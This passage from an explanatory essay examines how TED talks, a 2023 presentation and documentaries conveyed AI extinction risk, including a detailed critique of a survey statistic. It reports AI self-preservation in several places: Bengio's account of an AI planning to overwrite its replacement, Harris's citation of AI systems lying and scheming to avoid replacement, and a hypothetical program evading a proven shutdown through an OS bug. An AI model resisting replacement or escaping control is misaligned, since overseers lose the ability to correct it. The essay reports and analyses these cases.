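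A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, called this last claim false because countless trade, climate and disarmament agreements rest on good relations and mutual benefit. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The commenter is right about most treaties, but if Yudkowsky's premises are true, a single country that ignores the ban can kill everyone, and sanctions might be too slow. His request therefore depends on almost all of his other claims being true.

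### What the press and the audience made of it

Axios, MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson* and Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) reported his warning but left out his most drastic request, the destruction of data centres. Cool Hunting wrote that he had argued AI could make biological and chemical weapons, manipulate governments and spread false information. These dangers are more familiar than the ones he described on stage, and most would need only a malicious person with a capable tool. TED's description of the talk said that superintelligent AI "could probably kill us all", which is much milder than his prediction, and the talk's title turned the prediction into a question.

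The audience laughed nervously at several points and applauded, and many people stood. At first the talk was available only behind the paywall of TED's conference site. Then TEDxKanke, an Indian group that holds local events under TED's licence, put it on YouTube, apparently by mistake. On 7 May, *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (bayesed, 2023) drew LessWrong's attention to the copy. Some of Yudkowsky's supporters feared that early viewers would mistake it for a TEDx talk, which carries much less prestige. TEDxKanke took the copy down, and TED published the talk on 11 July, twelve weeks after Yudkowsky gave it.

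Those supporters also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had won the audience over. One commenter, who said he worked in the field because of Yudkowsky, thought him a poor speaker whose manner made people look for reasons to disagree, and who could be "devastating" as the public face of the cause. Another answered that the ovation came because Yudkowsky was blunt, emotional and clearly not seeking status, whereas a polished speaker might seem to have a motive. The first commenter accepted much of this and agreed that sounding unpolished might be fine as long as Yudkowsky didn't sound condescending.

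Viewers also disagreed about the laughter. Some thought the audience was pushing its fear aside, while others pointed out that Yudkowsky had been joking at several of those moments. One person wanted the talk to include specific takeover scenarios and explain plainly why an AI would want resources. Another liked the chess comparison but thought tiny machines sounded too much like science fiction, and preferred examples such as attacks on nuclear facilities or a stock-market crash.

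All of this comes from people who already worried about AI, and most of them were judging the audience's reaction from a video. Nobody surveyed the audience before and after, so the ovation could have been for Yudkowsky's argument or just for his evident sincerity. The invitation itself was of lasting benefit to him, and Hachette Book Group's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his publisher's biography, lists the TED main stage among his credentials.

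### The rest of the session

The playlist *Artificial intelligence* on TED's website gives the lengths of five of the session's six talks. It does not include the closing talk, in which Sal Khan presented an AI tutor for schoolchildren.

| Speaker | Length, including any questions | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | 30:09 | Release AI to the public and learn from its use |
| Yejin Choi | 16:02 | Smaller systems taught common sense and human values |
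| Gary Marcus | 14:02 | An international body to govern AI |
| Yudkowsky | 10:32 | A worldwide ban on large training runs |
| Alexandr Wang | 9:52 | Military AI for the United States and its allies |

Brockman had ChatGPT plan a meal, draw a picture of it, fill an online shopping basket and announce the result on Twitter. A handful of people gave him a standing ovation, according to Cool Hunting. Anderson then asked why there was not a huge risk of "something truly terrible emerging" as the systems grew. Brockman defended OpenAI's choice to test its products on the public. He said the company had feared that people would use them to tip elections, but the most common abuse was Viagra spam.

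The main disagreement of the session was over whether AI mistakes will appear while they are still small enough to correct. Brockman's method works if they do, but Yudkowsky argued that the mistake that matters will be too large to correct when it appears. The two men did not debate this, and TED publishes their talks separately. Brockman's video includes his interview with Anderson, so people who watch only that video still hear Anderson's question.

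Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that current systems were as clever as they looked. She showed large language models failing at simple common-sense problems and said that making them bigger would not be enough, just as nobody reaches the moon by adding an inch to the tallest building. She also used the paperclip example to show what an AI without human values might do. Bostrom had been writing about paperclips years before 2017, though Cool Hunting described the example as a game designed that year. Choi's point about values is compatible with Yudkowsky's. The common-sense failures are reassuring only while they last, and her examples came from 2023 models.

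In *The urgent risks of runaway AI — and what to do about them* (2023), Marcus, a cognitive scientist, worried about lies rather than extinction. He showed AI systems inventing news stories and warned that bad actors would use them to mislead voters. He wanted researchers to combine the statistical methods behind ChatGPT with more trustworthy systems based on logic, and he wanted a neutral, non-profit agency to oversee AI worldwide. TED's page for the talk showed 1,519,061 views on 27 July 2024, fifteen months after the conference. Russell's 2017 talk took nearly three years to reach slightly fewer views.

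Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, spoke right after Yudkowsky and said that America could not sit out an AI war with authoritarian states. A viewer who believed both men would have concluded that the race was both fatal and unavoidable. Wang's emphasis had changed by 2026, when, as Meta's chief AI officer, he warned that people might lose control of an AI that improves itself and asked the industry to question whether superintelligence was inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

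One of the six speakers, Yudkowsky, warned of extinction, which TED presented as the most extreme of several opinions about AI. Axios noted that less attention went to jobs and to the possibility that AI would enrich the powerful and harm people who were already marginalised. Marcus and Choi looked moderate because they stood between the enthusiasts and Yudkowsky, although they talked mostly about different dangers.

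A year later, Marcus (2024) reviewed the session in *TED, AI, and the test of time* and judged that the "realists", Choi and himself, had done best. He found the optimists' products still unreliable and saw no machine any closer to having the means or the motive to kill everyone. But he was assessing his own talk, and the test was unfair to Yudkowsky, who had given no date for extinction, because almost everyone, including most people who fear extinction, expected humanity to survive that year.

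### Proofs, incentives and disclosure

Yudkowsky's request was the most drastic made in a TED talk on the subject up to then. The speakers who followed him gave the same warning but mostly asked for less, making requests that a company or a parliament might conceivably accept.

Tegmark returned with a ten-minute talk, *How to keep AI under control* (Tegmark, 2023), at TED's AI conference in San Francisco in October 2023. According to Video Highlight's outline of the talk, *How to Keep AI Under Control*, he said that things had gone even worse than he predicted in 2018 and was surprised at how little governments had done to regulate AI companies. He proposed mathematical proof as the remedy. In *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023), a talk to researchers that December, he argued that safety measures that only try to prevent harm are not enough against a superintelligent opponent, and that harm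 has to be impossible under the laws of physics.

In this method, a person first writes down exactly what a tool must do. One AI learns to do the task, and a second extracts what the first has learned and turns it into ordinary code. An AI must then prove that the code meets the written requirements, and a short, simple program checks the proof. The idea works because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two numbers that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 does. People could therefore use an answer from an AI they neither understood nor trusted.

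Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, objected that a proof covers only what is in its model. He imagined a program proven to switch itself off within a day. On a real computer, it exploits a bug in the operating system, rewrites itself and keeps running. The proof was correct but did not include the bug. The first step is also difficult, because nobody knows how to write "do not harm people" as a mathematical requirement. Tegmark's approach looks much better suited to narrow software. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he described his team's attempt to verify a messaging app, and conceded that people were closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it.

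Liv Boeree, a poker champion and science communicator, left the machine alone and talked about the companies. Boeree (2023), in *The dark side of competition in AI*, used the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for competitions that leave every competitor worse off. Her first example was beauty filters, which influencers feel they have to use because everyone else does. An example with invented numbers shows how the same trap could work in AI. Two companies each decide whether to rush or to take time for safety:

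- If both take their time, each gains 3 points.
- If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing.
- If both rush, each gains 1.

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with 1 point instead of a possible 3. Boeree asked for leaders who would refuse to rush and would instead compete on safety. She cited Anthropic's policy of tying its precautions to its models' abilities as a step in the right direction.

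Boeree asked for comments on the Effective Altruism Forum in *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, and a researcher on alignment and game theory praised everything except the proposal that leaders refuse to race. A leader who refused might simply lose the job, the researcher wrote, so what matters is the penalty for refusing. A fine of 2 points for rushing would reduce the gain from rushing alone from 4 to 2, and turn the gain from rushing together into a loss of 1. Taking time would then be the better choice whether or not the other company rushed, so neither company would need an unusually selfless leader.

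Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, spoke at TED2024 about how to govern AI while experts still disagree about where it is going. She argued that governments need not wait for agreement and could make companies disclose what they are building, have outsiders audit it, and collect reports of accidents. These measures make sense whether the danger is extinction or faulty software, but they only produce information, which somebody still has to act on. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that Toner told a conference in Berkeley in 2026 that "long timelines aren't what they used to be," so there may be less time to act than she had assumed.

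Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft also spoke at the same TED conference, where he described AI as a new digital species. Anderson pressed him afterwards on whether such systems might collude and outwit people. In *Technoptimism, TED, and The Road to the Future*, Marcus complained that Suleyman barely acknowledged any present or future harm.

### Bengio and Tristan Harris in 2025

Yoshua Bengio opened his talk of 8 April 2025, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI — and a Safer Path* (Bengio, 2025), with a story about his small son discovering that letter blocks could spell his name. He used the story to represent the human capability, agency and joy he wanted to protect. He said he changed his mind about AI in January 2023, when he was playing with ChatGPT while his grandson played with the same toys. He realised that what he had expected to take decades or centuries might take only a few years. He signed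 the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but no pause followed. He said that when he repeated the warning, people heard just another apocalyptic prediction.

He worried most about agency, the ability of an AI to plan and act towards a goal. He cited a study in which the length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to 32 hours in just under three years. He then described an experiment in which an AI had read that a new version would replace it. The AI's written reasoning showed it planning to overwrite the new version with its own code.

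With this experiment, Bengio could cite an actual machine behaving as the extinction argument predicts, which Bostrom and Russell could not. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers told the system about the replacement to see what it would do. The result shows that an AI can form such a plan, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use or whether the plan would succeed.

Bengio's proposed solution was to build AI with no goals of its own. In a separate talk that month, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) called this "Scientist AI", a system designed to understand the world rather than change it. It could help with research and act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance of harm before each action. The action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough.

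The guardrail has to be strict, because small risks add up. If it allowed a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. Its risk estimates would also have to stay accurate for plans devised by an agent cleverer than any in its training data. And companies would have to install it, even though they make money from agents that act quickly and without interruption, so Bengio also asked for regulation.

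Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, spoke the next day. He had warned TED about social media in 2017 and had presented *The A.I. Dilemma* with Aza Raskin in 2023. In *The Narrow Path*, the edited text of his talk, Harris (2025) contrasted what a technology makes possible with what its makers' incentives make probable. Social media could have connected people, but companies earned money from attention, so addiction and division were the more likely results.

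He said that giving everybody powerful AI would probably lead to chaos, with fraud, fake videos, hacking and home-made pathogens, and that letting a few companies or governments keep it to themselves would probably lead to dystopia. He wanted a narrow path between these outcomes, on which power always comes with responsibility. He then admitted that all this assumed people could control AI, and cited tests in which AI systems had lied, cheated and schemed to avoid replacement.

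Harris argued that common knowledge could offer a way out of Boeree's trap. A company that thinks the race is inevitable will join it, he said, but if everyone knows that everyone else finds the race insane, the rational choice is to look for a way out. He cited the nuclear test ban, restraint over gene editing in human embryos, and the Montreal Protocol as precedents. But knowing that a race is bad does not by itself end it. Both companies in the example above can see the better outcome and still fail to reach it. Harris himself mentioned that countries had to build monitoring and enforcement to limit nuclear tests, and he granted that AI was much harder than any of his precedents.

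He proposed concrete steps that were modest compared with the danger: limits on manipulative AI companions for children, liability for faulty products, protection for whistleblowers and campaigns against mass surveillance. These address chaos and dystopia but would do little about a machine that resists control, except that whistleblower protection would help insiders report it. Still, voters could raise any of these proposals with a politician, and the published text links to a campaign that helps people in Britain and America write to their legislators.

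Bengio's talk lasts 14 minutes 52 seconds and Harris's 15 minutes 14 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared at the same conference for 47 minutes 29 seconds, longer than both talks combined. Anderson interviewed him live and so could challenge him, which doesn't happen in a scripted talk. TED's playlist of eleven AI talks includes Altman and Harris but not Bengio.

### TED in 2026

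AI was still on the programme when TED brought 99 speakers and performers to Vancouver in April 2026. *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026), TED's report on the second day, mentions both the "promise and peril of AI" and solar-powered teaching tools that work offline. That day's guest curators included Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and the social technologist Divya Siddarth. The third day covered AI, personal health and the history of sound, according to TED's *Health, wealth and AI* (2026).

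In July, TED (2026) announced that its next conference, in San Diego in March 2027, would have the theme "Our terrifying, exhilarating future", which it called "pretty stark".

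## The A.I. Dilemma presentation and its survey statistic

Two years before his 2025 TED talk, Tristan Harris gave a longer presentation with Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, on the same race between AI companies. The centre campaigns against the harms of social media, and many people knew the two from the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. According to the centre's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), they spoke at a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. The guests were leading technologists and decision-makers who could influence the future of such systems. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers, and the centre put a film of the talk online.

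A few minutes in, Harris told the guests that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent or greater chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI", a statistic he said had surprised him. He asked them whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who made it gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing with everyone aboard. He returned to the figure and the aeroplane near the end, but most of the talk was about other dangers.

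### First and second contact

Harris and Raskin called social media humanity's first contact with AI, because a feed such as TikTok's runs on software that predicts what will keep each person scrolling. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris said that the engineers were only trying to maximise engagement and did not intend the harm that followed. They called chatbots and image generators the second contact. Raskin suggested remembering the first as AI that curated what people saw and the second as AI that created it.

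The comparison with social media supports Bostrom's worry about badly chosen goals. It provides little evidence about the later steps of the extinction argument, because a social media feed doesn't resist correction. The companies could have changed their software at any time but had commercial reasons not to.

The talk was mainly about those commercial reasons. The speakers gave three rules of technology: a new technology creates new responsibilities, a technology that gives people power starts a race, and a race without coordination ends in tragedy. Harris said that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. Microsoft was already building its chatbot into Windows, and Snapchat had put one at the top of its users' friend lists. Raskin had tested Snapchat's chatbot that day by posing as a 13-year-old who was about to go away with a man 18 years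 older. Its replies were encouraging and did not identify the situation as grooming. This was the most convincing evidence in the talk, because the product was already on children's phones and anyone could repeat the test.

Raskin summarised the extinction argument in a few sentences, with the example of a person who wishes to be the richest in the world and whose AI kills everyone else. He called this a real concern but said it was not what the speakers had come to talk about. The audience therefore heard a probability of extinction but hardly any explanation of why AI might cause it.

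The presenters' requests addressed the race to release AI rather than the survey statistic. They wanted companies to slow the public release of large language models and to prove them safe first, as makers of drugs and aeroplanes must. They said that research could continue, whereas the open letter published later that month asked for a halt to training. They also passed on proposals from others that companies should know who is getting access to a new model and be liable if it leaks and does damage. They answered the objection that China would catch up by saying that Chinese developers were often copying American models, so fewer releases would slow China too.

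Harris also looked to television, recalling *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans had watched, and the discussion among officials and public figures that followed the broadcast. Raskin imagined a similar national programme with the heads of the AI companies and safety experts such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. The video's description, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*, suggested that viewers call their political representatives to ask for hearings and safeguards.

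Slower releases would do less about the danger the statistic refers to, because keeping a model from the public does not prevent attacks that begin in testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts.

### Chemistry, Persian and a nine-year-old

Harris said that language models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that researchers had noticed only the week before. He said ChatGPT was better at research chemistry than many systems trained specifically for it. He concluded that OpenAI had given more than 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas with supplies from Home Depot.

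Language models learn chemistry the same way they learn cooking or law, from the enormous amount of internet text that engineers train them on. The phrase "taught themselves" wrongly suggests that they decided to study it. Raskin added that nobody had known about the ability when the product went on sale, which is the worrying part. The inference from this ability to making nerve gas is much weaker, because a program can beat specialised software at research problems and still be unable to guide a beginner through making a weapon, which also takes ingredients, equipment and practical skill.

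Raskin's Persian example is similar. He said that engineers had trained a model to answer questions only in English, that at a certain size it suddenly began answering them in Persian too, and that no one knows why. But he also mentioned that the model's training text included many languages, so it had a source for its Persian. He described arithmetic as arriving just as suddenly. Some of that suddenness can come from how answers are scored. If a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right only 3 per cent of the time. If it improves steadily until it gets nine digits in ten right, that score rises to 59 per cent, so a chart of whole answers would show a leap even though the skill grew gradually.

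The speakers' most vivid claim was that GPT's theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking, had reached the level of a four-year-old in 2020, a seven-year-old in January 2022 and almost a nine-year-old that November. A machine with a nine-year-old's score on a theory-of-mind test need not have the rest of a nine-year-old's mind. Harris nevertheless compared training these models to training a nine-year-old with a dog clicker, and said the child would disobey as soon as the adults left the room. He added that there was no research on aligning such systems in the longer term. That was wrong, as Russell and Yudkowsky had both worked on the problem for years. Harris himself soon mentioned the field's safety researchers, saying that people building AI outnumbered them thirty to one.

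To support the claim that AI was making itself stronger, Raskin cited a system that had made 25 per cent of code run 2.5 times faster. If all the programs took equally long to begin with, the total running time would fall to:

0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 2.5 = 0.85

That is a saving of 15 per cent, which is useful but far from the "double exponential" growth Raskin was describing. He acknowledged that nobody had yet fully applied the method to the AI's own code. He was right about the direction, since AI companies now use their models to write much of their software, but he had little evidence for it in 2023.

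### From 4,271 researchers to 81

Harris's statistic came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted researchers who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, which means at least half of those who answered said 10 per cent or more.

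The numbers behind the claim shrink quickly:

- AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers.
- Of these, 738 replied, some of them only in part. That is 17 per cent.
- Only 162 answered this question, or 22 per cent of those who replied and just under 4 per cent of those contacted.
- At least 81 of them gave a probability of 10 per cent or more. That is about 2 per cent of the people contacted.

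Saying that only 2 per cent of researchers were worried would be as misleading as saying that half of all researchers were. AI Impacts gives each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short, so the 162 were a random sample of the people who took part, and the other 576 did not skip the question out of disbelief. In a sample of that size, chance would typically shift a share of one half by no more than about eight percentage points.

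The 3,533 people who never replied leave a more serious gap. If half of the respondents held this view, the true share would be 9 per cent if no non-respondents held it and 91 per cent if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but arithmetic alone cannot determine the true share.

Harris also picked the higher of two figures. AI Impacts asked a different random group of 149 people about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, without mentioning control. Their median answer was 5 per cent. This is odd, because a failure of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise, or that people tend to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

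Answers to a third question, about the overall effects of machines that outperform people at every task, partly support Harris. In response, 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome, and 25 per cent gave it no chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that the group added the two extinction questions to find out what people had meant by "extremely bad".

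An accurate version of the claim would have been: "In a 2022 survey, half of the 162 machine-learning researchers who answered this question saw at least a 10 per cent chance that we fail to control AI and go extinct or permanently lose our power." A version short enough for the stage would leave out the number of researchers but keep "who answered", because the figure covers only the respondents' opinions, and "or permanently lose our power", because people who have lost control of their future might still be alive.

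The aeroplane comparison has the same fault, since it implies that everyone on board dies. It also makes the respondents sound better informed than they were. Aircraft engineers have test flights and accident records, but these researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built, and publishing a conference paper didn't mean they were engineering the system that might fail. Still, the comparison serves its main purpose of making a small probability feel as alarming as it should. Hardly anyone would board a plane with even a 5 per cent chance of crashing, so Harris could have used the lower figure without weakening his point.

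The same survey had results that better suited his purpose. It quoted Stuart Russell's summary of the danger, which includes both misaligned goals and a machine's preference for staying switched on, and 58 per cent of those asked called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. However, only 27 per cent thought it was more valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI. The survey also found that 69 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. They could answer that question without estimating the probability of an unprecedented event, and the result directly supports a request to prioritise the research.

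### How the statistic spread

AI Impacts had already begun to shorten the question. Grace (2022), the post that announced the results, used "x-risk" for one outcome and "human extinction" for the other in the same sentence, although both questions had identical wording about disempowerment. The report's heading for the question about control mentioned only extinction. Harris's wording on stage was close to that heading, so he was not solely responsible for omitting disempowerment. The change from "respondents" to "AI researchers" removed a second qualification.

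By the end of May 2023, Bloomberg, Vox, *The Economist* and *Politico* had cited the survey, and *The New York Times* had cited it five times, according to a list kept by AI Impacts. One of the five was an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, written with Harris and Raskin. Harris and Raskin also made their argument on television that spring. Harris told the news anchor Lester Holt that "the race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness", according to the transcript in *Video Link*. They gave the talk again in May at Summit's *The AI Dilemma*, an event at sea, and the Aspen Ideas Festival's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) lists it among that year's sessions.

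Critics soon re-examined the survey. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin named Max Tegmark, Harris and Harari among those spreading a false claim, and remarked that an AI could have warned them about it. He also referred readers to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had published her own fact-check of whether half of AI researchers really believe there's a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill us all. The critics had good reason to object to the wording, but the researchers' concern was real, and it would also be wrong to conclude from the rebuttal that few of them saw any danger.

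Inaccurate reporting of AI Impacts' surveys continued after the talk. The next survey again asked about extinction or disempowerment, but Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would become uncontrollable and "wipe out humanity". Disempowerment was again left out, and the median estimate of a widely divided group was presented as the profession's collective view.

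### Who answers the survey

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with evidence from the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so fear of extinction could not easily have led people to take part. Those who saw a question nearly always answered it, and about 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

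Her strongest evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought put the median risk at 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents. Committed worriers therefore did not produce the result. But these respondents had at most discussed the subject a few times, so their answers are less expert as well as less biased by enthusiasm.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, and she suspected that junior researchers with less e-mail were more likely to reply. The response figures cannot address her point about the conferences, because they cover only people who were invited.

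Grace doesn't treat the forecasts as highly reliable, but she argues that they are useful because the surveys refute the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Her own claim is much smaller than Harris's, and the evidence supports it well.

### The larger surveys

AI Impacts has run the survey four times. The last column of the table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

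| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median risk of extinction or disempowerment, general question | Even chance of such machines by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | Not asked | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

In 2023 the group drew its list from six publication venues instead of two and wrote to around 20,000 people. It asked about extinction in three ways: from AI in general, from failure to control AI, and within the next hundred years. The median answer to each was 5 or 10 per cent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Still, 68 per cent thought good results from such machines were more likely than bad ones.

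AI Impacts collected the answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, says the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 1,489 people gave an average risk of 18 per cent. Of these, 51 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

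Harris's sentence was therefore closer to the truth in 2026 than when he said it. About 760 people in this survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance, compared with the 81 or so behind his original figure. To be accurate, the sentence would still need to say "researchers who answered" and mention disempowerment. The response rate had also fallen with each round since 2022, so more of the researchers contacted could disagree without the survey showing it. The survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts drew its names from conferences where those companies publish less and less.

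The doubling of the median from 5 to 10 per cent could reflect only a small change of opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49 per cent of respondents say 10 per cent or more and the rest say 5 per cent or less, the median is 5 per cent. If another 2 per cent of respondents move from 5 to 10 per cent, the median becomes 10 per cent.

The wording of a question can affect the results more than any change between survey years. The 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same event, and the group could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If researchers' answers depend this much on phrasing, a speaker who rewords the question when citing the survey may be reporting an opinion that no respondent gave.

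In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) later asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction question and compared their answers with those of 1,321 researchers. He does not regard the models' answers as independent judgments, because they probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts.

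## Documentaries about AI futures, 2009 to 2020

Documentaries about the future of AI made between 2009 and 2020 covered superintelligence alongside driverless cars, surveillance and robot companions. A feature documentary lasts four or five times as long as a TED talk, which is enough time to go through the extinction argument step by step, but directors mostly used the extra time to include more speakers and subjects.

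### How a documentary makes its case

Documentary directors usually make their case by choosing who speaks and in what order, rather than by stating a claim and defending it. If one interviewee says that machines will soon outthink us and the next says that nobody can control them, they seem to be making a single argument, even if they have never met. If no narrator spells out the connection, viewers make it themselves, and nobody on screen has to defend it.

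Pictures in a documentary can take the place of evidence. A clip from *The Terminator* shows only what a screenwriter imagined, but it is usually more exciting than footage of traders during a real stock-market crash. Music also affects how viewers feel about a remark before they have had time to think about it, and nobody in a cinema can pause the film to check a number.

### Kurzweil and the dissenters

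The earliest of these films, Barry Ptolemy's *Transcendent Man* (2009), is mostly about the promise of AI. It follows Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects people to merge with their machines by about 2045, a turning point he calls the singularity. Kurzweil takes handfuls of pills to live long enough to see it, and he hopes that AI will one day let him recreate his dead father. When he considers whether God exists, he answers "not yet". The film also includes critics, such as Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who expects a terrible war over whether to build godlike machines. Because the film is a biography, it encourages viewers to judge the forecast by Kurzweil himself, even though the grief that makes him want it to be right has no bearing on whether it is.

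*Plug & Pray* (2010), by the German director Jens Schanze, contrasts Kurzweil and the Japanese robot-builder Hiroshi Ishiguro with a dissenter, Joseph Weizenbaum, and gives him equal weight. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed when people confided in it. He spent much of his later life arguing that computers should not take over certain human roles even if they could. He objected to the ambition itself, so his criticism would apply even to machines that worked perfectly and harmed nobody. He died in 2008, before the film was finished.

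Doug Wolens organised *The Singularity* (2012) by topic, from thinking machines to brain implants to regulation. The 76-minute film has 25 speakers, or about three minutes for each. They include Kurzweil again, the defence secretary Leon Panetta, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who first spoke at TED eleven years later. The *Globe and Mail*'s critic found the environmental writer Bill McKibben, one of the sceptics, the most compelling because he appealed to feeling as well as reason. A *Forbes* reviewer liked the film but wanted more criticism of its basic premise, that technology grows exponentially. Wolens distributed it himself, releasing it digitally in December 2012 and starting screenings the following September at the 1,400-seat Castro Theatre in San Francisco.

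Greg Kohs's *AlphaGo* (2017) documents the 2016 match in which a Google DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Kohs presents the match as a sports drama about Lee's shock, his single win and the programmers' mixed feelings about beating him. The program makes a move that experts at first take for a mistake, but nobody in the film uses it to make an argument about extinction. A year later, another director used DeepMind's Go victories to introduce that argument.

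### *Do You Trust This Computer?*

That director was Chris Paine, best known for *Who Killed the Electric Car?*. His *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) runs for 78 minutes. The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer Dialogue List* (2018) sets out the cinema version over 35 pages, with notes on pictures and music. The number of pages on each threat roughly indicates how much of the film Paine gave it, though scenes with little dialogue take up little space.

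| Threat | Pages, roughly | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that collect personal data | 2 | Online prices that change with the customer |
| Lost jobs | 1 | Baxter, a factory robot |
| Machines that read or exploit emotions | 3 | Erica, a lifelike Japanese robot |
| Autonomous weapons | 4 | Drones that choose their own targets |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 5 | DeepMind's game-playing programs |
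| Software that misbehaves | 2 | The "flash crash" of share prices in 2010 |
| False news and manipulated elections | 4 | Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm |

The other pages deal with medicine, cars, consciousness and how machines learn. Loss of control gets the most space, about 11 minutes if every page takes equally long. Much of that covers computers winning at Atari games, Go and poker. The argument for why a superintelligence might harm people takes less than a page, or under two minutes. James Barrat, who wrote a book on the danger, says that research will not stop at human level. Max Tegmark adds that people might lose control, and Stuart Russell imagines a machine that tries to cure cancer in a way that conflicts with other things we care about. Elon Musk then compares humanity to an anthill in the path of a new road, much as Sam Harris had done at TED.

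Nobody in Paine's film explains why a machine would gather resources or resist being switched off. Russell had explained it to TED's audience a year earlier with his example of a coffee-fetching robot, but in the film he talks more about weapons. Near the end, Sean Gourley, who runs an AI company, says that people could not easily unplug a system spread across the planet, but he does not explain why the system would try to survive.

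The editing notes show how Paine and his team filled such gaps. In the notes, pictures of the "grid going down" follow Barrat's warning that enthusiasts do not expect the technology to get out of control, although nobody has described an AI that cut off the power. Footage of Nazis and other dictatorships introduces the claim that even a fairly stupid AI could change history. Elsewhere the notes include "scary drones", a "big hit" of music and a pause "for dramatic purposes".

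Paine also took clips from at least eight science-fiction films. Early on, a robot from *Terminator 2* crushes a skull, and then Jonathan Nolan, who co-created the television series *Westworld*, complains that Hollywood has made the public immune to the idea of a machine takeover. Paine may have wanted to confront viewers with images they already knew, but he reinforced the association with Hollywood that Nolan complains about. Nolan, a screenwriter, speaks more often than Russell or any other scientist in the film.

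Peter Singer, an expert on warfare, defends science fiction as a guide to the future. He says the Royal Navy laughed at Arthur Conan Doyle for writing about submarines blockading civilians, but the First World War proved him right. One successful prediction doesn't show that science fiction is a reliable guide. Testing that would also require counting the stories whose predictions failed.

Paine himself seems to have had a different catastrophe in mind. In his August 2018 *Director's Statement* for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, he says he wanted to explore the risks that Stephen Hawking had called existential, but he says the film's biggest concern is "the existential threat posed by autonomous weapons". Such weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, and Russell calls them weapons of mass destruction. But they differ from the danger Hawking warned about, because a drone that kills the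 people its owner wants dead is working as designed.

### The immortal dictator and the free weekend

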